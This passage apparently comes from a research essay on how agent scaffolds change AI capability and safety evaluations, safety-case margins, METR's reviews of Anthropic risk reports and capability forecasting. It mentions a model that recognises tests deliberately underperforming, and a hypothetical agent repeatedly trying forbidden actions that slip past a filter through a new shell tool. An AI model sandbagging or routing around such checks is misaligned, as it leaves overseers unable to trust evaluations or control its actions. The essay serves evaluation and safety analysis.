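How much this matters depends on whether the developer keeps the weights. A developer that serves the model through an interface can retest it when a new scaffold appears, restrict what it will do, or withdraw it. In their template, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer watches for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and will respond effectively. A developer that releases the weights can still watch for attacks and revise the safety case, but it can do almost nothing to respond, because anyone can copy and redistribute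 the weights. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect the safety case for an open model to need more foresight.

A model needs a larger safety margin if its weights are released than if the developer serves it. Suppose, for illustration, that new scaffolds raise a model's score by one point a month. A served model that the developer retests every three months needs a margin of three points, plus enough to cover any gains while the developer responds. A released model that people use for three years needs 36 points, plus an allowance for retraining, since users can change its weights as well as the scaffold.

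Serving a model instead of releasing its weights does not strengthen the inability argument, though. That argument has to hold without safeguards, so a developer that relies on being able to restrict the model is partly making a control argument. The developer is also relying on its own security, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without those restrictions, as if it had been released.

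### A worked margin

Suppose a model solves 20% of the proxy tasks, and experts judge that 50% would mark a dangerous level of skill, leaving a margin of 30 percentage points. The scaffold gains reported in earlier sections vary widely, and the table applies three of them to this model.

| Gain | Where it comes from | Score if points add | Score if odds multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Bound on most differences between production coding scaffolds (Liu and Han) | 25% | 26% |
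| 28 points | Claude Opus 4.7, worst to best scaffold on harder GAIA questions (Starace) | 48% | just over 50% |
| 46 points | An 8B model with and without Forge (Zambelli) | 66% | 96% |

The last column is there because a gain in points rarely carries over from one starting score to another. Opus rose from 55.8% to 83.7%, which multiplied its odds of success by about four. The same factor would take a model from 20% to just over 50%. For the five-point gain, the calculation assumes a rise from 80% to 85%, roughly where Liu and Han's models scored.

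For a capable model that evaluators have tested in one ordinary scaffold, 28 points is the right gain to assume. The figure comes from comparing two working scaffolds on a capable model. Part of the gap came from different tools. That would be a flaw in a study of agent loops, but it is no reason to discount the figure here, because a misuser can change the tools too. The true gain may have been as low as 14 points, but the developer should use the high end because it is the one claiming safety. Starace also cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which stronger elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%, almost the same gain.

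Five points would be too optimistic for this developer. That figure is the difference between finished products that share most of their parts, and it suits an evaluator who has already tuned several scaffolds and seen the scores level off. The 46-point figure comes from a small model in a loop that gave it no way to continue after an error. An evaluator who tested a model in such a bare loop should fix the loop and measure again instead of adding 46 points to a bad measurement. The 28-point figure is not a maximum, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained 56 points on a single task once it could run code.

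The 28-point gain therefore puts the model either two points under the threshold or slightly over it. Because of sampling error, the developer can't show that the model is under the threshold. If the 20% came from 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, and adding 28 points to the upper end gives 57%. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus two points would take roughly 1,500 independent tasks.

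More elicitation is a better use of the money. Suppose the evaluators tune several scaffolds until further work stops helping, and the best one scores 35%. They can then defensibly assume that current scaffolds could add another five points, for a total of 40%. The measured score has risen by 15 points, but the safety case is stronger because less of it is guesswork.

### When the scaffold is the safeguard

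A better scaffold threatens the arguments discussed so far, but in a control argument the scaffold can be what makes the system safe. The refund agent described earlier can't pay out more than the price of the kettle, however badly the model reasons, because a filter checks every refund against the order. Scaffold design can matter a good deal for safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who searched automatically for safer arrangements of several agents and reported a 79.4% improvement.

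Reliability that comes from the scaffold belongs to the deployed system. It isn't evidence of how the same model will behave elsewhere, and it can't be assumed to hold after the scaffold changes. In a hypothetical case, an agent tries a forbidden action 100 times a year and a filter blocks 99% of the attempts, so one succeeds. An update then gives the agent a shell, which the filter doesn't check, and a tenth of the attempts now go through it. All ten of those succeed, along with about one of the other 90. Harmful actions rise from one a year to about 11, even though the model and the filter are unchanged.

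Smaller changes can have the same effect. In two scaffolds, the run ended when GPT-6 Astra asked for help with a CAPTCHA. In a third, openJiuwen, the scaffold automatically sent a message to continue, and the model solved the CAPTCHA itself. A safety case that relied on the model stopping would have held in the first two scaffolds but not in openJiuwen. Upgrading the model can also make an unchanged check less effective, because how much the check catches depends on the model.

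A safety case that relies on a scaffold should therefore name the scaffold's version, tools, permissions and checks, and list the changes that require a new test. The older engineering definition of a safety case already implies this, because it refers to a given operating environment. Relying on a scaffold also limits who can use the argument. A company that runs its own agents can count on its own filters, but one that sells access to a model can count only on checks that run on its own servers, and one that releases weights can't count on any checks.

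### How scaffolds changed measured safety

If safety belongs to the deployed system, a model's score on a safety benchmark may not hold once the model is inside a scaffold. Gringras tested this with one model from each of six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered every question directly and in three scaffolds:

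- ReAct, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad as its tools;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first copy may revise it;
- map-reduce, which splits a question into sub-questions, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results.

Gringras registered the main design in advance, then collected 62,808 observations and analysed 60,112 of them. Of the 2,696 excluded observations, 2,000 were sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini.

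Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the critic each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set for treating two conditions as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

Much of that loss may come from the question format. Most questions were multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split them up, the separate calls usually lacked the options, so the model answered an open-ended question instead. In a further experiment, changing only the format and its scoring moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. One model scored 90% on the bias questions with the options and 99% without them. The scaffold had changed what the benchmark measured, and it isn't clear that the models had become less safe in a way that would matter to a user.

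The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but a developer's own model can still lose 17 points, as Opus did. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, and the Opus result is enough to justify that conclusion.

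The study provides less evidence about severe harm. Gringras used simple scaffolds built for the study, about three quarters of the ReAct runs never called a tool, and none of the benchmarks tested whether an agent would take a dangerous action. Gringras also built the test software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the map-reduce result holds when that model is excluded.

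### A safety case that depends on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines these kinds of argument. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. The first, an inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims are that serious misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes would probably limit the harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the company's overall rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

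In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were strong. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

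If a safety case rests mainly on limited capability, its conclusion depends on Anthropic having measured capability well. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, and its low score would then be a symptom of the problem the safety case is supposed to rule out.

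The conclusion also depends on capability staying the same. Much of the report concerns harm from internal use, so the scaffolds that matter most are the ones Anthropic's own staff use. A better internal scaffold could make an existing model more capable without a new release, and a company that reassessed risk only when it trained a new model would miss the change. Such a miss might not matter much if strong safeguards were in place, but in METR's assessment, the safeguards were not what kept the risk low.

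### Repairing inability arguments or running out of them

A developer can answer most of these objections with wider margins and regular retesting, and there is some evidence that this works. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development (R&D). METR thought the company's evidence was inadequate, in part because some of it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the release, its own evaluations had found the model incapable in key areas and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

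Months of public use had strengthened the safety argument, because users had tried the model in many scaffolds that no evaluator would have thought to build. However, this evidence arrives only after release, which is too late if the developer has released weights that nobody can recall. It is also weak evidence about abilities that people would use in secret.

Retesting can also be quick. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June and its successor, Mythos 5.1, by the start of September. For the second assessment, METR had ten working days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with an Anthropic staff member (METR, 2026). But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on past trends, and ran only a few tests of its own.

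In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but could not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. That judgement is reasonable, but unlike a score below a threshold, it has no margin that anyone could calculate, and it would be hard to say how much a better scaffold might change it. A scaffold that checked the model's reading of its instructions might remove the first weakness.

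By November the margin for safety was even smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much deeper access, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the security blog's reading of the report, the models had also saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of R&D, meaning that scores were too close to the top to show further progress. In cybersecurity, two OpenAI models have solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so OpenAI cannot argue that these models are safe because they are unable to attack a network like that.

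Margins and retesting can still support an inability argument for a model that scores far below the threshold in several well-tuned scaffolds, particularly if the developer serves it through an interface. They can't help once a model solves most of the proxy tasks, because no margin is left. Harder tasks postpone the problem, and METR wrote in June that it would need more of them. Once a model solves those too, the developer has to argue from control or trustworthiness and prove safety separately for each scaffold configuration. METR's October review suggests that this shift will be difficult, because limited capability was still the main reason to think the risk was low even though Anthropic already had monitoring and sandboxes in place.

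## Forecasting dangerous capability from model scores

Retesting shows what a model can do now, but strong safeguards take time to build, so developers and governments also want to know when a future model is likely to cross a danger threshold. Many forecasts start from model scores, the results of a model alone or in a minimal scaffold. If scaffolds supply a large or changing share of an agent's ability, such a forecast can be wrong even if it predicts future model scores perfectly.

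### From benchmark scores to agent success

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced the usual two-step method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. An average of this kind serves as a capability index.

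The second step fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index x to its success rate p on a set of agent tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Equivalently, the log-odds of success equal ax + b, so they rise linearly with the index. The constant a sets how steep the probability curve is, and b sets where it starts to climb.

In this example with invented numbers, a model with an index of 100 solves 20% of the tasks (odds of 0.25), and one with an index of 120 solves 50% (odds of 1). Twenty index points therefore multiply the odds by four, which gives a = 0.069 and b = −8.3. If the best models now have an index of 120 and gain 20 points a year, next year's will have an index of 140 and odds of 4, or a success rate of 80%.

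Ruan and colleagues tried this on two collections of agent tasks. They left out the top 10% of models, which included GPT-4, fitted the curve to the rest, and accurately predicted the missing scores. The predictions depended heavily on programming ability.

The formula has no term for the scaffold. Every agent score used to fit the curve came from an agent running in some scaffold, so the fitted values of a and b include the scaffold's effect. Using the formula to forecast therefore means assuming that future agents will run in scaffolds much like the old ones.

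### Two forecasts for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption visible with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The paper first compares six forecasting methods on 38 models and six question-answering benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly from an input. The other four use an intermediate index, either a weighted average like the one above or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

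| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a weighted average of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecast uses the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then capability from Elo, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores.

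The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The scaffold had a shell, a Python tool and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where the scaffolds often retried failed fixes or contained prompts written for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier were about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Switching to the public scaffold therefore multiplied the model's odds of success by 3.3.

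Pimpale and colleagues predicted, about a year ahead, that agents in January 2026 would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. For Cybench they predicted 55% and 66%, and they attributed the narrower gap to how little work had gone into eliciting hacking ability. They also forecast when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Their central estimate was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it would take years to show that the forecast was wrong.

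### What agents scored

In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, ahead of the Google and OpenAI models in the same comparison. The high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high. It also had scores reaching 90% around March 2026. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an April ranking, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, so that date was nearly right, although the next model on the list scored only 85%.

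The low-elicitation forecast did much worse. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own team ran current models in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold at least as thin as the one behind the forecast. The best model scored 76.8% and the tenth-best 70.0%, compared with a forecast of 54%. The forecast date for reaching 90% with low elicitation was January 2028. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, 16 months before that date, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

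Both Cybench forecasts were too low. *Cybench*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 89% of single attempts. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, but Opus 4.5 would still have scored 78% if it had failed the other five. Claude Opus 4.6, which was out by February 2026, solved all 35 challenges on every attempt. The high-elicitation forecast for reaching 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026.

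| | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 80.9% in Anthropic's own test |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% |

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for new models that learn to reason at length before answering, and that progress might therefore be faster than forecast. This omission is probably the main reason the forecasts missed, since most models in the February run had reasoning set to high. Memorised fixes may also have raised scores on SWE-bench Verified.

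The two forecasts also overestimated the benefit of good elicitation, which they implied would be worth 33 points in January 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was about four points, and it multiplied the odds of success by 1.3, compared with 3.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These comparisons were not controlled, since the prompts and reasoning settings differed. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, moving the same model from a standard scaffold to Claude Code still added 9.5 points. But on the benchmark used in the forecasts, newer models had made most of the extra scaffolding unnecessary, as we would expect if training teaches models to do what scaffolds used to do for them.

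A scaffold can also distort the data behind a forecast. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the research group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for this benchmark in February 2026. Epoch retested the most important models and now leaves the old results out of its default chart. A forecaster who fitted one trend line to the old and new results would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the models.

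### Stable rankings and unstable scores

One response is to forecast something more stable than a score. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It aimed to save money by running an agent on some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting its result on all of them. In the hardest test for our purposes, the prediction method learned from every scaffold except one and then had to predict results for agents using that one.

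With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the method still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Its predicted scores were less reliable. They accounted for 90% of the variation in actual scores when the scaffold was, or could have been, in the data used to fit the method, but only 65% when the scaffold was new. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than using the average score for every agent, although the predicted order was still nearly right.

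New scaffolds are not the only cause of the drop, because the figure fell further, to 54%, when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents instead. Most of the variety in scaffolds came from Terminal-Bench, since the other seven benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

The stable rankings show only that a sample of tasks puts complete agents in much the same order as the full benchmark does. Models can still change order when the scaffold changes, as in the reversals described in earlier sections. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives another example, with three models on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold and with Claude Sonnet in a second, and came last in a third. Each model's score moved by three or four tasks between scaffolds, but rerunning the same set-up could move it by two, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

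Even a perfectly stable ranking would not show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose three models solve 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks in the evaluator's scaffold, and 45%, 60% and 75% in an attacker's better one. The ranking is the same in both. If solving half the tasks marks the point of danger, the evaluator would judge all three models safe, although two of them are dangerous in the attacker's scaffold. Ndzomga likewise advises against using the reduced tests for absolute claims about capability.

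### Two ways to put scaffolding into a forecast

The simplest correction for a better scaffold is to add a term δ, making the log-odds of success ax + b + δ. This shifts the whole curve to the left. In the invented example, a scaffold that multiplies the odds by four has δ = 1.39 and raises the current model's chance of success, at an index of 120, from 50% to 80%.

Using a fixed δ means assuming that the scaffold multiplies the odds by the same amount for every model, and the evidence does not support this. In *LongHarness Bench*, the best scaffold multiplied the odds by 7 for one model and by 1.4 for a stronger one. Ruan and colleagues avoided the assumption by fitting separate curves with and without a technique, so that the slope could change too. On school mathematics problems, having models write out their reasoning helped more as the models improved. Taking a vote among five such answers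 showed a much weaker trend. Fitting two curves takes more data than estimating one shift, because several models of different strength have to be run both with and without the scaffold.

The other approach converts a scaffold's benefit into an equivalent increase in training computation, which forecasters already track. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with computation C does as well with the scaffold as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

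Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. In one case, a model with six billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model trained to spot correct answers picked one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26. Writing and checking 100 solutions took about 200 times as much computation per problem as writing one. In another case, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold that searches through possible actions beat GPT-4 at short programming tasks. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train, by common estimates, so the gain was above 10.

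These figures are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They relied on published results, which tend to overstate a technique's benefit, and their estimated gain of about 400 for the same search scaffold on a question-answering task came from just two data points. They gave no figure for many agent scaffolds because the bare baseline is a problem here too. A bare model cannot browse the web or run code however long its developer trains it, so no amount of training computation matches the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead.

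The two approaches are connected because a shift of δ equals δ/a index points, and dividing that by the number of points models gain each year converts it to time. In the invented example, the scaffold's δ of 1.39 equals 20 points, or 12 months of model progress. A scaffold that doubles the odds is equivalent to six months of progress. If a tenfold increase in training computation also added 20 points, the first scaffold would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and the second a gain of about 3.

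The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues allow the same conversion with real data. In them, agents reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified 22 months earlier with high elicitation than with low, and the difference on Cybench is six months. At the growth rate they cite, a doubling every nine months, the computation used in the largest training runs would grow about fivefold in 22 months. Models also improve through better algorithms, so matching the scaffold with computation alone would take more than a fivefold increase, which fits the range Davidson and colleagues found.

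The actual delay was much shorter. The first score above 90% in the April ranking and the 97% score with mini-SWE-agent were about five months apart, and the thin scaffold may have passed 90% before September. A conversion into months can therefore go out of date quickly and needs to be recalculated for current models.

### Long sequences and the 80% horizon

Some forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon instead of using the index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR found that an exponential trend fits the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line. Starace points out that these forecasts have the same weakness, because the scaffold affects each horizon too.

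Forecasts based on time horizons also require a choice of success rate. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all work, and the attacker cannot repeat any of them. If each stage is as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If each stage is as long as its 80% horizon, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. For an even chance overall, the agent needs to complete each stage 87% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore a far better guide to long unbroken sequences, though it still slightly overstates how long the stages can be for an even chance of success.

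Kwa, West and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. At that ratio, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be roughly 23 to 34 minutes, compared with more than two hours at 50%. METR added its warning about results above 16 hours in the same update as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of between two hours 40 minutes and four hours at the same ratio.

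Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, the choice between them mostly changes the date of a forecast. The 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. If horizons doubled every six months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length 12 to 16 months after the 50% horizon.

A working external check weakens this dependence. If the attacker can tell whether a stage has worked and can retry it up to twice, a 50% chance of success per stage rises to 87.5%, and the five-stage attack succeeds 51% of the time. In that case, the 50% horizon is the right one to watch.

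That calculation overstates the danger because it treats attempts as independent. GPT-5 consistently failed about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, so even with unlimited retries and a perfect check, it would get through only two thirds of such stages, and through all five about 13% of the time. A check therefore moves the relevant horizon part of the way from the 80% horizon towards the 50% horizon. How far it moves depends on how many of the failures are consistent and on whether the target allows retries, which a live network may not.

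### Margins, scaffold trends and direct tests

Forecasters could respond in three ways. One is to keep forecasting from model scores and add a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar buffer for evaluations, which triggers protective measures before a model reaches the level considered hazardous. A margin is easy to apply, and the shrinking gap on SWE-bench Verified suggests that it doesn't always have to be huge. But the margin has to cover errors in forecasting the models as well as the scaffolds. The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 23 points too low after only a year. A developer who had added the 28-point margin from the safety-case example would have had five points left to cover scaffolds that nobody had built yet.

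Forecasters could also give scaffold progress its own trend, but the data for one are poor. Better scaffolding added about 40 points to GPT-4o's score on high-school hacking challenges, while a year of changes to Claude Code added almost nothing to Claude Opus 5's score on hard coding tasks. A line through results like these would mean very little. A separate trend could also count the same progress twice because, as Guo and colleagues describe, developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the models, so gains that first came from scaffolding later show up in the model's index.

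A separate scaffold trend makes the most sense for a model whose weights are already public. The model's index stays fixed unless someone retrains it, so much of any further gain would come from better scaffolds. To measure the trend, evaluators could run the same few public models every year in the best scaffold available. This would cost much less than testing a new model.

The remaining position is that only direct testing is adequate. The record above supports this, at least for release decisions, because a forecast that misses by 23 points cannot show that a model is below a threshold. Direct tests also depend on the scaffold, but evaluators can improve the scaffold and test again, while a forecaster has to guess how much a better one would add. However, nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a developer that waits for the test may put safeguards in place months too late.

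Forecasts are therefore more useful for planning when to prepare than for judging whether a model is safe. To decide when to prepare, a developer should use the high-elicitation curve and plan around the early end of its interval rather than the central date. On Cybench, that would have moved the deadline for safeguards from December 2026 to April. Claude Opus 4.6 was out by February, so even April would have been two months late. The developer would still have had to test each new model.
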